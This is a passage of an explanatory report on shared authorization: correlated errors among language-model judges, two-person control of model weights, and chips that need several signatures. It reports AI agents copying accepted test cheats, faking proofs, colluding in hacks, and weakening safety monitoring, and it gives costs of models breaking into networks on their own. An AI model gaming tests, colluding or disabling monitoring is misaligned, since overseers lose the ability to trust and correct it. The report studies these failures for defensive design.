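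Among doses that required a double-check, the odds of an error were 11% lower when nurses made one. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the double-checks may have made no difference. The study found too few independent checks to show how well they work. Where policy left the choice to nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, but more careful nurses may also have chosen to make more checks.

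Other research on double-checking is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a 30% lower risk of missed doses with double-checking, but also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked. It studied only cases where an error had occurred, so it cannot show whether double-checking made errors rarer.

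Reduced effort explains part of the disappointing record. Nurses skip or shorten checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the check is unnecessary. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which staff looked for planted hazards, participants dealt correctly with a median of six of the eight hazards but completed only one of the seven steps of the double-check.

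### Auditors whom the polluters paid

Checkers can have a reason not to report problems, for example when the party they check chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, a pattern that carelessness alone would not produce.

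The researchers randomly assigned some of the plants to a different system for two years. They picked the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants reduced their emissions, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

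The 7% and 59% figures imply that the old auditors passed at least 88% of the plants that broke the limit. If each plant had hired a second auditor on the same terms, both auditors would have passed at least 77% of violators, even if they had judged independently. If the 80% reduction applied equally to these plants, one auditor under the new system would have passed about 18%. Reforming one auditor's terms would therefore have caught far more violators than adding a second auditor, which matters for AI companies that choose and pay their own outside auditors.

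The experiment is strong evidence that regulators can make a checker more independent. But the researchers changed auditor selection, payment and repeat measurements at the same time, so their main comparison cannot show how much each contributed. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement may report honestly even to a client who chose and paid for the audit.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

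AI companies increasingly use language models to review other models' work, because having people read it all would be too slow and expensive. How much protection comes from requiring several models to approve an action depends on how often they make the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by picking at random among the three wrong options. On a second dataset, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

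Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how such similarity affects judging. They had nine models mark written answers from dozens of others without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for those models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a rival Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. A judge that shares a misconception with another model tends to accept the resulting error. The study shows only a correlation, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

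Newer models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better of two responses. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and on the voting measure the three counted as only 1.41 independent judges.

Suppose each judge errs 8% of the time, and a pair wrongly approves a request when both judges prefer the worse response. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The pair is therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent keys. This estimate assumes that the judges' errors on this benchmark resemble those they would make on real requests.

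A weaker model can sometimes be a better second check than another leading model. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models and much smaller open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. By the same arithmetic, a leading model and a small one that errs 34% of the time would both err on 3.6% of cases, fewer than two leading models would. But if the models err as often on good requests as on bad ones, this pair would wrongly refuse 38% of good requests, compared with 11% for the two leading models.

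Choosing models from different companies seems to do little to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine slightly older models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate. The nine models counted as about 2.2 independent voters, and the three most similar pairs each came from two different companies. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that small models misjudged the same quantities in the same direction, and that models from one family were not clearly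 more alike than the rest.

People may be more independent of one another than models are, but the two are hard to compare. Kohli estimated that ten people count as four to six independent voters on the same questions. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so any mistake that most of them shared was not counted. Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But the people and the models answered different questions, which weakens the comparison.

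Two brands of model can seem independent in one test but not in another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But in Kohli's main test, Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair, with a correlation of 0.60. The results do not contradict each other, because the versions and tasks differed, but they show that nobody can certify two brands of model as independent in general. An operator would have to measure the models' errors on the kind of request they will check, and repeat the measurement after each update.

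Measuring correlation between pairs of models can understate how often a larger group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all answered the same 16 of 480 questions wrongly, or 3.3%. Their average pairwise correlation was 0.46, but a standard statistical model would need a correlation of 0.88 to produce that many unanimous errors. An estimate based on pairs would therefore have made the group look much safer than it was. With only 16 such questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.9% to 5.4%.

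The value of a group also depends on the rule for combining its answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a rule that required all 15 to agree could have approved a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of them, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone. That is about as good as 1.8 independent keys, or slightly more, each as accurate as the best model. However, under this rule a single weak model could block any correct answer.

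### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

The models in these tests worked separately, but AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often see one another's work. This can make them fail together even when they would behave well alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified.

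In the first experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Vaid then showed other agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. Agents seem to have taken the acceptance as permission, but the cheat also gave them working code for an otherwise impossible task.

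That reviewer's record is encouraging for shared authorization. It was the same model as the agents, gpt-5.6-luna, and it still caught nearly every cheat. A model that cheats while doing a task may recognise the same cheat when reviewing the code, so two parties that use the same model do not always fail in the same way. However, the cheat in this experiment was fairly plain to anyone who read the code.

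Most of the 17 experiments used that one model, and most began with a planted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The agents did the work rather than approving it, so the results apply to key-holders only by analogy. But a key-holder who can see that two colleagues have already approved a request is in a similar position.

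The same thing has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of accepted ones. One agent found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to the library, so agents that searched it for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

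### Sagan's case against extra guards

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might do harm. Safeguards that look separate may fail from a common cause. Guards may relax because they expect somebody else to notice a threat. And each new guard is one more person who might secretly work for thieves.

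The experiments strongly support the first of these points, but common causes usually reduce the benefit of an extra check without making things worse than having no extra check. The paired programs shared many failures but were still far safer than one program. An extra check can make things worse when it needs new shared equipment, as when Bybit's three signers relied on one web page that thieves could alter.

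Reduced effort can make two checkers worse than one, but only if they relax a great deal. If a lone checker misses 5% of bad requests, two independent checkers do worse only if each misses more than about 22%, because 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 5%. Staff who carry out one step in seven might relax that much. The study of children's medicines does not settle the question, because its results are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm.

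The danger from insiders depends on what the new person can do. A guard who can open the vault alone gives thieves one more person to corrupt. Sagan's objection largely does not apply to a key-holder who can open the vault only with the consent of others. It applies again if the organisation appoints more key-holders without raising the number who must consent, because thieves can then choose whom to corrupt.

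None of these experiments measured how often checkers secretly work together. The students had no reason to sabotage their programs, and the nurses had no reason to harm children. The Gujarat auditors did have a reason to approve what they should have refused, but they were helping the plants they audited, not one another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real cases in which OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, and Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing a software maintainer to accept malicious code. These incidents show that agents can collude, but not how often an AI reviewer would collude with the agent it reviews.

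Together, the studies support a weaker claim than Sagan's: an extra checker often adds much less than its designers expect. The clearest evidence that an extra checker can do harm comes from majority voting. Kohli found that a panel of nine judges became more accurate when any one of six of them was removed. A majority can outvote the panel's best member, but that member can still refuse under a rule that requires everyone's consent.

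### A different remedy for each failure

Two key-holders may approve a bad request because both made the same mistake, because one or both barely looked, or because at least one saw the problem and approved anyway. The record can show the same two signatures in all three cases.

| | Shared error | Reduced effort | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest example | Programs that used the wrong circle | Nurses who skipped most of the check | Auditors who reported readings just under the limit |
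| How to detect it | Compare errors on cases with known answers | Plant bad requests and watch the checking | Have an outsider repeat the check |
| Main remedy | Different information, methods and tools | Hide the first answer and require the second checker's own | Change who appoints, pays and can dismiss the checker |
| What does little | Asking everyone to try harder | A third signature | Better training |

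The most direct way to measure whether key-holders pay attention is to occasionally plant a request that they ought to refuse, and record how many approve it. Airports use a similar method when they show screeners X-ray images of weapons that are not there. Somebody would have to make sure that an approved test had no real effect, and key-holders might dismiss a genuine emergency as another test. The method also gives little information about collusion, because colluding key-holders would refuse the tests and approve only the request they had agreed on.

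Assigning checkers at random, as in Gujarat, makes collusion harder to arrange because the key-holders cannot tell in advance who will check a request. It does not prevent shared errors if every candidate uses the same AI model to assess requests, and with only two or three qualified people there is little to randomise.

Hiding earlier approvals until everyone has decided addresses priming and imitation, but it can also hide warnings. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single message from an honest agent reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Timing mattered in a later experiment, where 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record already showed the cheat as accepted. A sensible procedure would therefore keep approvals secret until the last key-holder has decided, but share any objection immediately.

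## Two-person control of model weights inside AI companies

AI companies guard their model weights partly by requiring any employee who wants access to get a colleague's approval. This rule works well against one bribed, coerced or careless employee. It works much less well against threats that come through something both employees share, such as a login system, a supplier or a chief executive. AI is also changing who does the work that the rule was meant to check, and how easily an outsider can attack the people who check it.

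### How an engineer reaches the weights

Suppose a server running a new model keeps crashing, and an engineer needs to examine the machine that holds the weights. Under two-person control, the engineer has no standing access to that machine. In the procedure described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the engineer authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets authorization from a second person at the time of the request. The system then grants access for a limited time and revokes it automatically.

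Because nobody has standing access, a thief who takes over an engineer's account can't use it to open the weights unless the engineer has temporary access at the time. The colleague can judge the request by its written reason. Automatic expiry prevents what happened at Ronin, where a permission that nobody withdrew gave the thief the fifth signature. A log of requests and approvals that nobody can edit lets investigators work out who did what.

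A separate control limits how much data can leave the protected network. The weights of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, so a slow enough connection makes them hard to steal even for someone who has got into the network. The American research organisation RAND (2024) gives the example of a server that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 285 years. A thief could make the copy smaller by storing each weight less precisely, because models still work reasonably well with 4 bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, the copy shrinks to 250 gigabytes and takes 71 years. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller.

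RAND's other example is an allowance of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. One corrupt researcher would need about 21 years to take the 250-gigabyte copy, and two would need about ten. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. The allowance therefore protects well against a bribed employee but poorly against a breach of every account at once.

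### How many colleagues can approve

Two-person control sounds like a 2-of-2 rule, but if any authorized employee can approve any other's request, it is a 2-of-n rule, and n matters a great deal. Suppose each authorized employee has an independent 0.5% chance a year of coming under an adversary's control:

| Authorized employees | Risk if one can act alone | Risk if two must agree |
|---|---|---|
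| 5 | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 22.2% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 9.0% |

The percentages are illustrative and apply only if two compromised employees can find each other, as they could if one intelligence service controlled both. On these numbers, a two-person rule among 100 employees is less safe than letting any one of five employees act alone.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. For a company that wants protection against insiders, RAND suggests at most 100 people with access through an interface that limits output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies.

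Picking the approver at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would also help. A corrupt engineer with one accomplice among 19 colleagues would have about a 5% chance of being assigned that accomplice, and in every failed attempt an honest colleague would see the strange request.

### RAND's security levels

RAND based its recommendations on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

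| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware security keys, a log that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No standing access, two approvals for sensitive code, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
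| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No way to recover a lost key, eight independent layers |

RAND places two-person control at SL3, the first of its security levels that deals with insiders. The control covers changes to sensitive code as well as access to the weights, because anyone who can rewrite the software guarding the weights can open them without permission. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass the second approval, for instance by forcing a change through with a command or editing the files directly. Each full copy of the weights, such as one for a new data centre, needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

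The number of independent layers doubles at each of the two levels above SL3. RAND's reason is that state attackers may know of many unreported software flaws, so any one layer may already have failed. At SL5, RAND also removes the override path for keys, so a company could lose access to its own model. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about the lower ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

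### What the companies have promised and what they do

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) proposed two-party control for every system used to develop, train, host or run frontier AI models. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already used the method widely, argued that small AI companies could afford it too, and suggested that governments make it a condition of their contracts. Anthropic was still implementing it at the time. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described two-party authorization for access to weights as one of more than 100 security controls in place.

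OpenAI similarly said in 2024 that staff need approval from more than one person to access storage containing model weights, and that the permission expires. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly RAND's SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommended levels are goals, so they are weaker evidence about practice than a description of a working system.

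Anthropic's account is the most detailed, but it is self-reported. Anthropic says outside auditors examined an early design of the controls and suggested important improvements. Their review provides some evidence about the design, but little about how carefully colleagues read requests. Anthropic also acknowledged some gaps, calling its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and listing the reduction of "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as further work.

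The standard that these controls were built to meet also excludes threats from the people whom two-person control mainly governs. It covers ordinary employees but not "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Two-person control may well stop such an insider, since it requires a colleague's consent, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections as a whole would. The standard also excludes state programmes that specifically target the company.

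An announced control can also leave a large gap in coverage for months. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in a report in August 2026. The filters don't control access to weights, but the case is a reason not to treat a published list of controls as proof that each one works everywhere.

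### What a second approval prevents

Spies can recruit employees more easily than most people imagine. RAND points out that a recruiter doesn't have to admit working for a foreign government. The recruiter might ask an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast to help slow it down, or one who wants more openness to help with transparency. Other employees may accept money for a favour that seems harmless and then be threatened with exposure. Under two-person control, the recruiter needs a second employee, and anyone the recruiter approaches may report it. Coercing one employee is also less useful, because that person can't deliver the weights alone.

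Employees are more often careless than disloyal. If an engineer enters a password on a fake website, the thief still needs the engineer's physical key and a colleague's approval. How much the approval step helps depends on how carefully the colleague checks the request. The requester writes the reason for access, so the approver starts from someone else's answer, as nurses do in a primed check. Nearly all requests are legitimate, so it is easy to approve them by habit.

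An attacker who has secretly taken control of an engineer's laptop can wait until the engineer makes a genuine request and then use the session it opens, even though both employees have followed the two-person rule. The limit on outgoing data may then be the only thing that prevents a theft.

### What the two employees share

Most companies run a single login system. RAND lists single sign-on among the basic measures of SL1 because it gives attackers fewer ways in, but whoever controls the system may be able to pose as both the requester and the approver. In the example with 20 employees, the two-person rule left a risk of 0.45% a year. If an attacker also has a 1% chance a year of taking over the login system, the total rises to about 1.4%, more than two-thirds of it from the login system. Physical keys reduce this risk unless an administrator can register new ones through the same system.

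Administrators can also add approvers, exempt an account or change the program that checks for the second approval. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on one technical remedy, confidential computing. The processor keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the people who run the machine cannot read it. The technology was not ready for production use in mid-2024. It also moves some of the trust to the processor's manufacturer, whose chips may be in every server.

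RAND would bar third-party services from accessing the weights at SL3, but this is hard for AI companies to do because they rent much of their computing from cloud providers. Anthropic requires these providers to have equivalent controls, including approval for access, so its two-person rule depends partly on how well the providers enforce their own controls.

Contractors' access can let outsiders use a model without obtaining its weights. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's skill at cyber attacks. Members of a private online group were using it the same day, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Fortune (2026) summarised. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from Anthropic's past practices, which hackers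 had learned from a breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

The group used the model regularly for about two weeks and still had access when Bloomberg published its story. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and that the group was reportedly not using the model for cyber attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no sign that the activity had reached its own systems.

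The group seems to have needed only one contractor's credentials and some leaked knowledge to use the model. Nobody reported a theft of weights, so the incident is not a failure of two-person control over them, and Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But a company can require two people to approve access to the weights while a single outside login gives access to much of what that rule is meant to protect.

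Senior management is the most awkward common cause of failure. One attack method RAND lists is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's executives cooperate, perhaps for payment. An investor or business partner can also gain enough financial leverage to get access that looks legitimate. For SL4, RAND recommends vetting investors and giving the security team enough authority to resist other parts of the company. These measures are useful, but the security team still works for the same executives.

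### When AI agents write the code

RAND's rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code assumes that people write and review it. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it, only one person has looked at it, even if a second agent reviews it too. The two agents may make the same errors, as the experiments with AI reviewers showed, and one misleading instruction planted in a file could affect both.

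Anthropic said in 2025 that it used Claude to help review routine changes to code, especially in less sensitive files. This is reasonable as long as someone has correctly identified which files are sensitive. A change to a harmless-looking configuration file may alter who can approve access.

Agents can also weaken a control without requesting access. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Neither case involved the theft of weights, but an agent that can edit the monitoring software could override the control without being listed as a key-holder.

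The same month, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they concluded that the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards around them. If they are right, Anthropic cannot assume that its present controls will be enough for more capable agents.

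Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its leading agents and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Such monitoring could strengthen two-person control, because an AI reviewer can compare an engineer's stated reason with everything the engineer does during the session, which a busy colleague won't do. A company could let the reviewer block a request but never count it as one of the two required approvers. It could also bar whoever started an agent from approving that agent's work. The reviewer's errors could then cause wrongful refusals, but two people would still have to fail before a request was wrongly approved.

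### A cheap attack on several key-holders

Shared authorization also relies on it being hard to attack people one by one, and this is quickly getting easier. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest one without human help in every run they completed. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it.

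GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict their use for hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

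The network also simulated a company, not a set of key-holders' laptops, so the price does not apply directly. But if reaching one key-holder's machine cost $168, reaching five would cost $840. Anyone who could afford to attack one could afford to attack all five, so adding key-holders would do little to deter a thief.

Cheap, capable attacks raise the chance that each key-holder is compromised. If that chance rises from 5% to 30%, the chance that two fully independent key-holders are both compromised rises from 0.25% to 9%. Such attacks may also raise the part of the risk that key-holders share, because a flaw that an AI finds in one employee's operating system will probably also work against a colleague who uses the same system. If half of the 30% comes from shared flaws, the chance that both are compromised is about 17%.

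Other tests show that the models still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in tests against real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the most difficult group. A real company also has people watching its network, and a physical key that needs a human touch is an obstacle to software working alone. OpenAI nevertheless said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out the "Critical" level in its own safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

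AI companies can use the remedies proposed after the wallet thefts, such as separate signing devices from more than one maker, to make these attacks less correlated. For SL4, RAND also recommends stripped-down work computers such as Chromebooks, laptops that do little beyond running a web browser and so give attackers fewer programs to search for flaws.

### A key-holder outside the company

None of these measures constrains executives who agree among themselves, but a key-holder who works elsewhere could. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a company's leaders jointly decide to hand over the weights when they should not. Requiring more internal approvals hardly reduces the risk, because the leaders can replace anyone who refuses. Requiring approval from an outsider who would wrongly consent 5% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the leaders' own, would cut the annual chance of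 a wrongful handover to 0.05%. The outsider would also normally use a different login system and different equipment.

Requiring approval from outside the company suits decisions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as copying the full weights to a new site, changing the list of approvers or switching off the log. Routine work, such as restarting a crashed server, doesn't need it. RAND already treats full copies as exceptional events that need several approvals, so an outside approval could be added to those.

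Companies have good reason to worry about secrecy, because someone who approves the transfer of a new model learns that it exists, where it is going and roughly when the company will use it. A company might handle this as Anthropic did for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers saw much confidential evidence, but Anthropic removed from the published version most of what they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts.

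So an outsider can see sensitive material without publishing it, and the secrecy objection is weaker for a key-holder than for a public reviewer because a key-holder only has to answer yes or no. But a company may share too little, leaving the outsider to approve requests without knowing what they authorize, as Bybit's executives did. An outsider's view can be narrow. In METR's earlier review of the risk report, the reviewers worked from that document alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

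Delay is easier to manage. If one outsider is unreachable 5% of the time, the company could name three and require consent from any one of them. All three would be unreachable only about 0.01% of the time. But the company could then take a bad request to whichever of the three was most compliant. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly consenting, the chance that at least one would is 14.3%, and the risk from the company's leaders rises from 0.05% to 0.14%, still far below 1%. Emergency action to cut off access should need no outside consent.

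Adding key-holders also gives an attacker more devices, offices and people to study. The contractor in the Mythos case was an outsider whom Anthropic had trusted with access. An outside key-holder who can only approve requests, and cannot act alone, is much less dangerous, but the risk rises if they also need an account on the company's network to inspect those requests. RAND's advice for suppliers would apply here: anyone who can reach sensitive material should be as well protected as the company itself.

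Who picks the outsider also matters. An auditor chosen and paid by the company would face the same pressure as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. A regulator would be independent of the company but not of the government, which may want the model for its own purposes.

Even a well-chosen outsider has little power if the company's administrators control the software that counts the signatures. An independent log might reveal that they had changed the software, but possibly only after somebody had copied the weights. The outsider's refusal would reliably stop the company only if it were enforced by something the company could not alter, such as a lock built into the chips that run the model.

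## AI chips that run only with several parties' signatures

A lock built into an AI chip would go wherever the chip went and restrict whoever owned it, including a company's own executives. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count and only a few companies can make.

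Researchers have proposed several ways to make AI chips depend on more than one party's consent. The proposals differ most in what happens when one party does not sign. Under some, the chips stop, so a refusal could halt AI development, while under others the existing rules continue, so a refusal could leave a dangerous project running.

### Three designs

In the most direct design, as Sastry and colleagues describe it, AI chips would start a large training run only after every required party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think perhaps only extreme circumstances would justify it. They cite permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons, as a precedent, though the Thor missile, with its British and American keys, is a closer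 one.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to be able to pause AI everywhere at once. His *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes putting a trusted chip in industrial AI hardware that would let it run only if three major international bodies signed every week. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The signatures would be "device-independent" (quoted in Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"*), so the signers could not keep the hardware of one company or army running while they stopped the rest.

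The purpose is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if an AI close to superintelligence starts behaving dangerously. Buterin thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause such a disaster, and expects governments to exempt them from ordinary safety laws. According to Asianet Newsable, he argued for such a pause button again in December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres.

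In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more general device called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data entering or leaving the AI chip. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys inside and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

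The owner could use the processor to prove facts about the chip's work, for example that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing. The processor could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. A rule could require several states to approve each large training run, so FlexHEG could enforce the design that Sastry and colleagues describe.

| | Signed training runs | Weekly signatures | FlexHEG rules |
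|---|---|---|---|
| What the parties sign | One training run | Permission for all industrial AI chips | A new set of rules |
| How often | Before each large run | Every week | Perhaps every three months |
| If one party does not sign | That run does not start | All the chips stop | The old rules can continue |
| Can the signers single out one user? | Yes | No | Only by agreeing on a rule that does so |

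### Signing every week

Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies fails to sign in 0.1% of weeks, independently of the others. Each body would miss a week about once every 19 years. The chips need all three signatures every week, or 156 a year, so the chance that at least one is missing in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or 14.5%. Industrial AI would stop by accident about once every six years.

Under a 2-of-3 rule, the chips would stop only if two bodies failed to sign in the same week. The chance of that is about 3 × 0.001² in any week, or 0.016% a year. However, any two bodies could then overrule the third, including the one without military ties. If the chips ought to stop and each body has an independent 10% chance of signing anyway, the chips would keep running 0.1% of the time under the 3-of-3 rule and 2.8% under the 2-of-3 rule.

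A grace period can achieve the same reliability without letting anyone be outvoted. If the bodies sign every week but each signature lasts two weeks, the chips stop only when one body misses two weeks in a row.

| Rule | Accidental stop in a year | Chips run on when they should stop | Longest wait after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3, signatures last one week | 14.5% | 0.1% | 1 week |
| 2-of-3, signatures last one week | 0.016% | 2.8% | 1 week |
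| 3-of-3, signatures last two weeks | 0.016% | 0.1% | 2 weeks |

The last row assumes that missing one week doesn't make a body more likely to miss the next, which is optimistic. A clerk's mistake may stop a body from signing for a day, but a lawsuit, a war or a lost key can stop it for months. If each body had an outage in 0.1% of weeks and half of the outages ran into a second week, the chance of an accidental stop would be about 7.5% a year. A longer grace period would cover more of these outages but would also let a dangerous system run for longer after a body had decided to stop it.

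Each body could instead make its own signature more dependable by dividing its key among several officers in different places. This would cause no delay unless the bodies all used the same faulty signing software. If a body signed months ahead, as the operator of the internet's root key did during the pandemic, it could not stop the chips during the period it had signed for.

An accidental stop would also do less harm if the chips slowed down instead of shutting off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Offline Licensing, a scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That 99% cut is at the top of Buterin's range, and the remaining performance might keep a few essential services going.

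Three international bodies may not decide independently, because the same large states may fund and govern all of them. If each body had a 10% chance of wrongly signing, and half of that chance came from pressure on all three at once, the 3-of-3 rule would fail 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if the bodies were independent. The effective number of keys would then be 1.3.

A pause would also be more secure if more bodies supported it. If all three stopped signing, a thief would have to steal three keys to get the chips running again. If only one stopped, the thief would need only that body's key, because the other two would still be signing.

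### Who could change FlexHEG's rules

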